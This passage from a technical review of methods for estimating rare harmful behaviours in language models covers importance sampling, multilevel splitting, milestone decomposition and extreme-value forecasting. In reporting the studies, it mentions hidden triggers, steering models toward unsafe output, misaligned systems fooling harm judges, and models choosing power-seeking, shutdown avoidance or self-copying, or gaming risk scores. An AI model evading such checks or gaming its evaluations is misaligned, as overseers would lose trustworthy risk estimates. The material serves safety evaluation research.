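bits of evidence, where one bit halves the odds. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones yields 3.17 bits when it fails. A passive benchmark with rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match it. A campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous systems and 85% against acceptable ones yields under 0.6 bits, so a high attack success rate alone is no measure of a test's value.

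Each trial here is a whole campaign, so an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response, has run one trial. To estimate $q_1$, evaluators also need a positive control, a reference system known to have the capability, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the rate measured on one. Small control experiments leave both $q_1$ and $q_0$ very uncertain. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against a dangerous reference system and one of ten succeeds against an acceptable one, the exact 95% intervals extend down to 55% for $q_1$ and up to 45% for $q_0$. At those limits, a failed campaign provides 0.3 bits of evidence, compared with 3.17 bits at the observed rates. No positive control exists for a capability level that no system has yet reached.

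## Sampling methods for events too rare to observe

A million trials with no successes only bring the upper bound on the success rate down to about three in a million, and few evaluators can run that many. Statisticians have two standard ways to study rarer events with fewer samples. Importance sampling makes the event artificially common, then corrects the estimate for this. Multilevel splitting approaches the event in stages, each common enough to measure. Both can reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of thousands or more, but neither automatically keeps the guarantee of an exact interval.

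### Importance sampling

Let *f(x)* be the probability of a case *x* in the situation the evaluator cares about. A case can be a query that users might send or an answer that a model might give. The evaluator picks another distribution *g*, called the proposal, under which the dangerous behaviour is more common, and then:

1. draws *n* cases from *g* instead of *f*;
2. records which of them show the behaviour;
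3. gives each success the weight *f(x)/g(x)* and each failure zero;
4. averages the results over all *n* draws.

The average estimates the right quantity because the *g* in the weight cancels the *g* that produced the draw:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\left[\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ shows the behaviour}\}\right]=\sum_{x\ \text{shows it}} g(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}=p.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in response to one phrase, which makes up one in a million ordinary queries. The evaluator uses a proposal distribution that produces the phrase half the time, so each observed misbehavior has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. About 5,000 of 10,000 draws trigger the misbehavior, and the estimate is one in a million with a standard error of 1% of that value. Plain sampling would need ten billion queries for the same precision.

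Suppose there is a second trigger phrase that the evaluator doesn't know about. It makes up nine in a million ordinary queries, so the true rate is ten in a million, but the proposal produces it only once in ten million draws. A sample of 10,000 draws therefore has a 99.9% chance of missing it. If it does, the estimate is still about one in a million, and the 95% interval calculated from the spread of the results runs from 0.98 to 1.02 in a million, even though the true rate is ten times higher. The interval is so narrow because it measures only the variation among the weighted draws, none of which contain the second phrase.

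The importance sampling estimate is unbiased here, but an evaluator who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get a figure that is a tenth of the true value. Once in a thousand repetitions, the second phrase appears in the sample with a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to nearly 1%. These rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the average over all repetitions is correct. If the proposal could never produce the second phrase, even the average would be too low.

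The evaluator can get a valid upper bound by proving that no triggering case has a weight above some number *M*. The true rate *p* is then at most *M* times the success rate under the proposal. The exact interval gives an upper limit *U* for that success rate, so *p* is at most *MU* with the stated confidence. For example, if a behaviour can occur only in a kind of query that makes up 1% of use, the evaluator can sample only from that kind. *M* is then 0.01, and 300 clean trials give a bound of about one in 10,000 instead of one in 100. However, it is difficult to prove that the behaviour can't occur elsewhere.

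Mixing ordinary cases into the proposal avoids that assumption. If half of the draws come from *f*, no weight can exceed 2. But if no events are observed, the guaranteed bound is twice what plain sampling would give with the same number of draws. Importance sampling can improve on the rule of three only if the evaluator knows something about where the event can happen. Without a proven limit on the weights, it yields a point estimate but no guaranteed bound.

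### The language-model problem

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a randomly drawn input leads a model to output one particular token (a word or word fragment). The model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so a given input produces the target either every time or never. In the notation used earlier, every *e(q)* is 0 or 1, and *p* is the share of inputs that produce the target.

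"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and unconnected English words. The tokens in each input were independent, apart from some fixed ones. The paper obtained reference values by running each model on 2³² samples (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. It then selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per estimate. In that many plain samples, a target with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear 0.66 times on average, and one with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear 0.00007 times.

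Two of the paper's methods use importance sampling. ITGIS samples a token more often the more it raises the target's score on average, and it treats each input position separately. MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. This lets it find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

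The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, work without finding an input that produces the target. They record the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and calculate how often the target would score highest under an assumed distribution. The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation into a part that matters especially for the target and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Combining them this way is valid if the two parts are independent, but QLD only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

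Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability *p* with the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/\hat p-\ln(p/\hat p)-1$. It is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
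| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best. The random walk overtook the position-by-position method on the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in them. Even the best four-layer loss, 1.48, is what a method would get by underestimating every probability by a factor of 3.8 or overestimating every one by a factor of 11.

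The scores also overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Some estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula, $a\hat p^{\,c}+b$, in which the constant *b* turns every zero into a small positive number. They fitted the three constants using the true probabilities of the other tokens, which someone estimating an unknown risk would not have.

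Finding no successes with importance sampling is also weaker evidence of a low success rate than finding none in plain trials. After 65,536 draws without a success, the exact upper bound of about 0.005% applies to the success rate under the proposal distribution. It does not limit the success rate in ordinary use unless the evaluator can bound the importance weights.

Wu and Hilton still favour further work on activation extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find examples of the behaviour and is therefore at least as hard as a search for attacks. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A secret trigger in a model could be just as hard to find. Extrapolation avoids the search by relying on an assumption,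 however, and more data doesn't correct the error if that assumption is wrong. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved at first and then levelled off, still performing worse than importance sampling.

None of the four methods provides an upper bound. The tests also differed greatly from a realistic dangerous capability, which would involve long outputs or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out.

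### Rare answers to a fixed query

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to full answers from five open chat models and estimates the elicitation probability of each query separately. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

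One importance-sampling method draws answers from an unsafe version of the model being evaluated. It creates this version through activation steering, which takes the difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and adds it while the model writes, making harmful answers more likely. Each answer is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. These weights vary wildly if the sampling distribution is too far from the original model, so the method blends the two models' probabilities at each token and sometimes returns to the original model after the first few tokens.

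Estimates from 1,000 steered samples per query generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and they obtain estimates around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. They reached comparable accuracy for sycophancy and hallucination, and the reduction in samples was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

This comparison is weakest for the rarest answers. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues excluded queries with no harmful answers from the comparison. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for the probability of a harmful answer from the Phi-4 model to one request. If that is right, 10,000 plain samples would almost certainly contain no harmful answers and would support an upper bound of 0.03%. The estimate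 is 60 million times lower than that bound, and the difference depends entirely on whether the steered model can readily produce every kind of harmful answer that the original might give.

Blending ensures that the proposal can produce any answer the original model can, which importance sampling requires, but it doesn't limit the importance weights enough for a useful bound. If the blend gives the original model a half share at every token, the weight of a single token is at most 2, but the weight of a 100-token answer can reach 2¹⁰⁰. The result is again only a point estimate. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which many outside auditors don't have, and a judge model that can recognise harm. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that the judge misses.

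### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting requires a score *S* that measures how close a case comes to the event, and a series of thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which is the event itself. With $L_0=-\infty$, the probability is a product:

$$P(S\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(S\ge L_k\mid S\ge L_{k-1}).$$

The evaluator draws a population of cases, often called particles, and records the share that passes the first threshold. The evaluator then discards the rest and copies the survivors to restore the population to full size. Next, the evaluator changes each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold, until the copies are spread out over the cases above it. The evaluator records the share that passes the next threshold and repeats the procedure until the threshold reaches the event.

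Take six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, and 1,000 particles. The target probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the particles at each level are independent draws from the cases above the previous threshold, the share that passes has a relative variance of

$$\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\times 1{,}000}=0.009.$$

For small errors, the relative variances of the factors add, giving a total of 0.054 over six levels and a relative error of about 23%. The populations contain 6,000 particles in total. With 6,000 plain samples, an evaluator would expect 0.006 events and would almost certainly see none. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million samples to reach the same relative error.

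Counting particles leaves out the random steps, which can take up most of the computation. If each particle takes 900 steps between levels, the six-level calculation requires 4.5 million evaluations of the score, about a quarter as many as plain sampling needs. The advantage grows quickly for rarer events, because each further factor of ten adds only one level. For a one-in-a-billion event, splitting with the same settings takes 7.2 million evaluations and has an idealised error of 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion samples to match that error.

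Under these ideal conditions, splitting can also give a valid upper bound. If the evaluator fixes the six thresholds in advance and divides the permitted error of 5% equally among them, and 100 of 1,000 particles pass each one, the exact upper limit for each level is about 0.125. Multiplying the six limits gives an upper bound of just under four in a million.

In practice the particles are related because they descend from a few survivors, and the steps may not spread them out enough. Suppose most of the event's probability lies in an isolated pocket that holds one in 100,000 of the cases above the first threshold. A population of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no cases from the pocket. If the small steps can't cross into it, every later level misses it too, and the final estimate is too low even though the calculated error is still 23%. Real applications of splitting therefore normally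 give a point estimate.

### Splitting among a model's activations

Small steps are hard to define for text, because changing one token can have a large effect. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies splitting to activations, which are lists of numbers that can change by tiny amounts. It uses the models, distributions and target probability range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ from Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Its method, GA-AMLS, starts from 65,536 activations recorded just before the model's output step. The score is the target token's margin over the highest-ranked other token, and the event occurs when this margin reaches zero.

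The method keeps the best-scoring 40% of 2,000 particles at each level, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. The earlier formula gives an idealised relative error of 13%. The random steps must follow a distribution, so Parulekar and Liu assume that, after rescaling, each coordinate of the activations independently follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but gives extreme values more probability.

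The assumed distribution mattered much more than the sampling error. Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 targets, including 24 they added because earlier estimates had been far too low. Repeated runs on one target typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less. Errors varied much more between targets, with standard deviations equivalent to factors of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and input distribution. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variation in error, so an evaluator who repeated the calculation to measure its uncertainty would have missed almost all of it.

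Further tests on the two-layer model linked the worst errors to the tails of the assumed distribution. On hexadecimal strings, the hardest inputs, Parulekar and Liu counted how many of 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The count was 11 with a normal distribution, one with the Student-t distribution they had chosen, and zero with still heavier tails. The choice of distribution made little difference on two other kinds of input. The 65,536 recorded activations contain almost no information about one-in-a-billion events, so they can't be used to determine which tail is right.

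The sampler may also find activations that no possible text could produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their results as diagnostic evidence and state that they are not certified bounds. Even the idealised version of their method would bound only the probability under the fitted distribution.

### Scoring underestimates more heavily

Parulekar and Liu also propose a loss function that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so it can score raw estimates without adjustments based on the true answers. For a true probability *p* and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

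$$L(p,\hat p)=\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{a}}\,dt.$$

The small constant ε prevents the loss from becoming infinite at zero. The average over targets multiplies each loss by $p^{a-2}$, so errors by the same factor count about equally whether the target is common or rare. The exponent *a* sets the relative loss for underestimates and overestimates. At *a* = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has about the same loss as one ten times too high. At *a* = 2 with ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss, which is 6.7 for the low estimate and 1.4 for the high one. For errors by a factor of 1,000, the losses are 992 and 5.9.

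Average losses were as follows:

| Method | *a* = 1.5: 1 / 2 / 4 layers | *a* = 2: 1 / 2 / 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS (splitting) | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized roughly equally, splitting does better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD does better on all three, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Neither method is accurate in absolute terms. Splitting's best average, 17, is equivalent to overestimating every target by a factor of about 110.

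The importance-sampling methods did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison but come last in Parulekar and Liu's. Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates, so the many estimates of zero receive the full penalty. They also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

A safety audit can reasonably favor methods that overestimate, but QLD's tendency to overestimate doesn't make its estimates upper bounds. At *a* = 2, the loss from an overestimate in this range of probabilities is at most about 20, even if the estimate is 100%. QLD's average loss on hexadecimal strings was about 14,600 for the two-layer model, so some of its estimates there must have been far too low. An evaluator can't tell which ones without knowing the true probabilities.

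The reference probabilities for the rarest targets are themselves uncertain. At a true probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion reference samples contain about four occurrences, so the reference value has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with fewer than 20 occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD under the symmetric loss. Splitting still did better on the rarer of the remaining targets, but on the two larger models QLD did better for targets with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

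Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD. On the two-layer model, it takes nearly seven minutes, compared with just over one second for QLD. These results all come from models with at most four layers, and Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the same patterns of error appear at modern scale.

### Milestones and expert help

Evaluators of AI agents have tried a similar decomposition without looking inside the model. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided long tasks into milestones that the agent must complete in order, which amounts to splitting with thresholds chosen by people. They started the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the previous ones, estimated its chance of completing that milestone, and multiplied the results.

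If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of three milestones, it completes the task once in a thousand attempts on average. There is a 90% chance that a hundred complete runs would include no successes. A hundred attempts at each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone and give an estimate of the overall rate with a relative error of 54%.

The product gives the chance of completing the task by the planned route. If an agent succeeds after skipping a milestone, doing the milestones in another order or finding a different solution, that success counts toward the true rate but not the estimate. Researchers later tested the method on ten short tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It worked well when they counted only runs that passed every milestone in order. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval in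 seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were generally too low. In one task, the estimate was 56% and the actual success rate was 91%.

Multiplying exact upper limits for the milestones therefore gives an upper bound on success by one route, but not on *p*. The product would also bound *p* if the evaluator could show that no other route exists, which may be nearly true of a task such as installing a program and then using it. Multiplying lower limits is more dependable, because other routes can only raise the true rate. Both calculations require representative starting points, since an agent that continues from a human-written solution may do better or worse than one continuing from its own work.

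For milestones that the agent never completed, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. At every step the agent proposes several continuations, ranked by the probability the model gives them, and a human expert picks the first that seems likely to make progress. If the choice at step *j* has rank $i_j$, the estimated success probability is

$$\prod_j \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

Even when the agent's top-ranked continuation is always good, each step multiplies the estimate by one half. A task with 20 such steps gets an estimate of about one in a million, although the agent might complete it every time. In the later tests, these estimates had little relation to measured success rates, and a trivial task that the agent completed 96% of the time got an estimate of 0.4%. The method measures how much help an agent needs, which can be informative, but it gives neither an upper bound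 on *p* nor a usable point estimate.

As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one complete human solution word for word. The model could also succeed in other ways, so this probability is a lower bound, and the true success rate may be many orders of magnitude higher.

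## Extrapolating from common risks to rarer ones

Sampling methods have to produce the dangerous behaviour or come close to it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, instead estimates rare events from ordinary data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river records. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured how likely each of a few hundred queries was to produce a harmful answer, then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest among up to 90,000 queries. Such forecasts need relatively few queries, but they assume that the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape beyond the data.

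### The limit laws

Let $M_n$ be the largest of *n* independent draws from one distribution. It tends to grow with *n*, so statisticians subtract a centre and divide by a scale, both of which may depend on *n*. If the rescaled maximum settles into any non-trivial distribution, then with a suitable choice of centre and scale that distribution has the form

$$G(z)=\exp\left\{-(1+\xi z)^{-1/\xi}\right\}, \qquad 1+\xi z>0.$$

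The shape parameter ξ determines how the tail behaves. If ξ is positive, the tail falls off only as a power law, and very large values remain fairly likely. If ξ is negative, the values have an upper limit. If ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−*z*)), the Gumbel distribution, which is the limiting distribution for normal, log-normal and exponential data.

A companion result covers all values above a high threshold *u*. Under the same condition, the amount by which a value exceeds *u* approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution with the same ξ and a scale σ:

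$$P(X>u+x \mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

At ξ = 0 the right-hand side is exp(−*x*/σ), so the logarithm of the probability falls in a straight line as *x* grows.

Small differences in ξ lead to large differences in estimates far from the data. Suppose one case in 100 exceeds *u*, and σ is 1. The level that one case in a million exceeds is 4.2 above *u* if ξ is −0.2, 9.2 above it if ξ is 0, and 26.5 above it if ξ is 0.2. An evaluator with 1,000 cases has about ten above the threshold, and an estimate of ξ from ten values has a standard error of roughly 0.3, which is too imprecise to distinguish these three tails. The theorems don't determine which tail to use either, because they describe a limit and give no general rule for how high the threshold must be.

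### A straight line through the ten worst queries

A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably pass a test with one attempt, but its elicitation probability *e(q)* of 0.001 shows how close it came to failing. Jones and colleagues convert this probability to a score,

$$\psi(q)=-\ln\big(-\ln e(q)\big),$$

which rises with *e(q)*. It is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, 0.37 for one half and 4.6 for 99%, and it has no upper limit.

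They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail (ξ = 0), by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls predictably as a developer uses more computation. Searching through more queries for the worst one resembles further optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy is plausible, but the limit theorem equally allows the other two tail shapes.

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. A Gumbel-type tail makes its logarithm nearly linear at high scores:

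$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b, \qquad a<0.$$

The method estimates *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Let *Q(n)* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. By definition *S*(*Q(n)*) = 1/*n*, so −ln *n* = *aQ(n)* + *b*, and therefore

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

The published paper has ln *n* − *b* in this last step, which doesn't follow from the line before it. The evaluator converts a score back into an elicitation probability by calculating exp(−exp(−*Q(n)*)).

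Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the 1-in-100 query and 10⁻⁵ for the 1-in-1,000 query. Their scores are −2.626 and −2.443, and the line through them has *a* = −12.63 and *b* = −37.77. For the 1-in-100,000 query, the formula gives a score of −2.079, or an elicitation probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. With the printed sign, it would give 98%. The paper's forecasts had much smaller errors than that, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

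Such forecasts are quick to check because, on a straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln *e(q)* by the same factor, here 5/6. The base-10 exponents of *e(q)* therefore go from −6 to −5, then to −4.17 and −3.47. If the line continues, the exponents approach zero and *e(q)* approaches 1, so the method assumes that some sufficiently rare query works almost every time. If the most effective query possible succeeded only 1% of the time, forecasts for sufficiently rare queries would be too high.

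### Three quantities to forecast

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* deployment queries. Jones and colleagues forecast it with the one-in-*n* value, *Q(n)*. The actual worst-query risk varies between deployments and exceeds the true one-in-*n* value with probability $1-(1-1/n)^n$, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues give a formula for any threshold τ. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ with probability $1-F(\tau)^n$. They estimate *F* from an evaluation set. But if no evaluated query exceeds τ, the observed share is 100% and the formula gives zero however large *n* is, so the evaluator has to fit the tail of the distribution instead.

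Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To estimate it, the evaluator finds the *n* at which the line reaches that threshold and reports 1/*n*. In the example, the line reaches 1% at an *n* of about 100 million, so the estimated frequency is about one query in 100 million.

Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one harmful answer appears when each of *n* queries gets one answer:

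$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-e(q_i)\big).$$

Jones and colleagues simulate the aggregate risk, drawing elicitation probabilities from the evaluation data for common queries and from the fitted line for rarer ones. Aggregate risk can be much larger than the worst-query risk. If the line in the example described all queries, the aggregate risk would be about 0.9% for 100,000 queries and about 60% for ten million, even though the one-in-ten-million query would succeed only 0.4% of the time.

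### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 topics related to chemical and biological weapons and other dangerous substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. Jones and colleagues tested these queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For each query, they usually calculated the exact probability that the model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. This calculation requires no sampling, but the result can be far lower than the probability that the model gives a harmful answer of any kind.

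They forecast from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the worst-query forecasts with the actual results in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the scores, which treats −ln *e(q)* as log-normal. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
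|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For the worst harmful query, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the misses were large. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,500.

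The fitted line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal baseline did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method. But even the exact one-in-*n* value would be an underestimate about 63% of the time, so the fitted line, at 34%, tended to run high. Overestimating is the safer error, though about a third of the forecasts were still too low.

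The behaviour-frequency results help to separate sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of evaluation queries, from error caused by assuming the wrong tail shape. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the line's error from 0.84 to 0.76 but raised the baseline's from 3.3 to 4.0. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many random evaluation sets, the line's error halved to 0.38, while the baseline's fell only from 3.7 to 3.5. Much of the line's error was therefore sampling error, whereas nearly all of the baseline's came from assuming the wrong shape. A real evaluator has only one evaluation set, so can't use this averaging to reduce sampling error.

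For misaligned actions, the queries were 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself or important information elsewhere. The errors for the worst prompt were very small partly because some cases were easy. When no prompt in the evaluation set made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the error was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well at predicting average tendencies over groups of ten questions. Choosing an option in a quiz is also quite different from taking a misaligned action.

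A smaller experiment sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, typically 100 per query, and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17, while using the worst evaluation query as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. The forecasts anticipated 75% of the cases in which a deployment query succeeded more than half the time but no evaluation query did. Sampling at this scale can't measure elicitation probabilities far below one in a hundred, and Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure small ones.

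Most of these tests extrapolated by two or three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six, and no experiment has checked whether the line holds that far out.

### Putting an interval around the forecast

Jones and colleagues give no intervals for individual forecasts and leave uncertainty estimates to later work. Standard methods can provide them if the evaluator accepts the line. In the earlier example, suppose the evaluation set has 1,000 queries, and *k* = 10 of them score above *u* = −2.626, the 1-in-100 value. If the tail is straight, the amounts by which they exceed *u* are exponential with mean σ = −1/*a*. Writing $\bar x$ for their observed average, the log-likelihood of σ is

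$$\ell(\sigma)=-k\ln\sigma-\frac{k\bar x}{\sigma}.$$

The log-likelihood is highest at σ = $\bar x$, which is 0.079 in the example. An approximate 95% interval contains every σ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, and with ten values it runs from 0.57 to 2.0 times $\bar x$. The forecast score for the 1-in-100,000 query is *u* + σ ln 1,000, so its elicitation probability lies between 0.004% and 1%, with a central estimate of 0.034%. For the one-in-a-billion query, the interval from the same ten scores is 0.13% to 34%. These intervals treat *u* as known, and allowing for error in *u* would widen them somewhat.

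Alternatively, the evaluator can use the bootstrap, fitting a new line to each resample of the 1,000 queries and reporting the middle 95% of the forecasts. As with clean results, resampling can't produce anything worse than the data contain, and 37% of resamples leave out the highest score. A parametric bootstrap avoids this problem by drawing new scores from the fitted line, but it assumes that the line is right. If the elicitation probabilities are estimated from a limited number of answers, the evaluator should resample the answers too.

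Both methods give an interval for the one-in-*n* value, but the worst query in a particular deployment also varies by chance. Even an evaluator who knew the line exactly would have to use the value for one query in 1.95 million to be 95% sure of exceeding the worst of 100,000 queries. In the example, that value is 0.18%, about five times the 1-in-100,000 value.

None of these calculations accounts for the possibility that the assumed shape of the tail is wrong. Suppose the tail of the scores has ξ = 0.2, with the same *u* and σ as in the example. The 1-in-100,000 query then has an elicitation probability of 1.4%. An evaluator who assumes a straight line and has ten typical values above *u* gets an interval from 0.009% to 2.9%, which contains the true value only because it is so wide. With 10,000 queries and 100 values above *u*, the typical interval narrows to 0.04% to 0.25% and excludes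 the true value.

Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution estimates ξ from the data and gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty. With ten values, though, ξ is so uncertain that the interval may be too wide to use. If *u* and σ stay fixed, changing ξ from −0.2 to 0.2 moves the forecast from 0.003% to 1.4%. Conformal methods that fit a tail beyond their calibration data also depend on the tail's shape, and proofs show that no method can extrapolate this way without some assumption about it.

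### When the line misses a rare kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed where the Gumbel-tail method goes wrong and tested it on other models. They split its error, the forecast score minus the highest score in deployment, approximately as

$$\text{error}\approx T+C-G.$$

*T* is sampling error. Fitting the tail requires knowing how rare each of the top scores is, but only their ranks are available. The usual convention assigns the *i*-th highest of *m* scores a rarity of *i*/(*m* + 1), which on average places the top scores too close together in the tail. The forecast therefore rises too fast as queries become rarer. On a perfectly straight tail, with ten fitted scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast matches the worst score expected among 4.6 times as many queries. This bias may help explain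 why the original forecasts tended to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias but not the random scatter.

*C* comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than a straight line implies, and too high if it is lighter.

*G* arises when deployment includes a rare, especially risky kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works far better than the others. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such queries, while 100,000 deployment queries will contain about ten. If the evaluation set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. They may fit a straight line perfectly and give a narrow interval. Switching to a generalised Pareto fit doesn't help, because no score in the data comes from the rare kind.

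Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The risk was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They made each forecast from 44 prompts and repeated each test on 200 random draws. For all eleven open models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the median forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend as models got larger. These figures are worse than a typical result because they come from a small evaluation set and each model's worst deployment size. They still show that the method can underestimate risk, even though it tends to overestimate it.

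Other measurements on WildChat had errors in the opposite direction. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 in deployment, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores, including reply length and a classifier's toxicity rating. Schwarzer and Niekum think three of these scores flatten out near an upper limit, which a straight line would overshoot. An evaluator therefore can't make the forecasts safe by adding a fixed margin that worked for another behaviour.

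Schwarzer and Niekum try to make the forecasts more accurate by fine-tuning the model. They train it on many sets of queries, splitting each at random into a small evaluation part and a large deployment part, and penalise the difference between forecast and outcome. In an artificial game in which a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models' ordinary replies. A gentler version of the training left those replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which cuts the typical error by a little under half. The improved forecast applies only to the retrained model, so a developer would have to release that version. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing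 the password later in its reply. They recommend checking the model with measurements that were not used in training.

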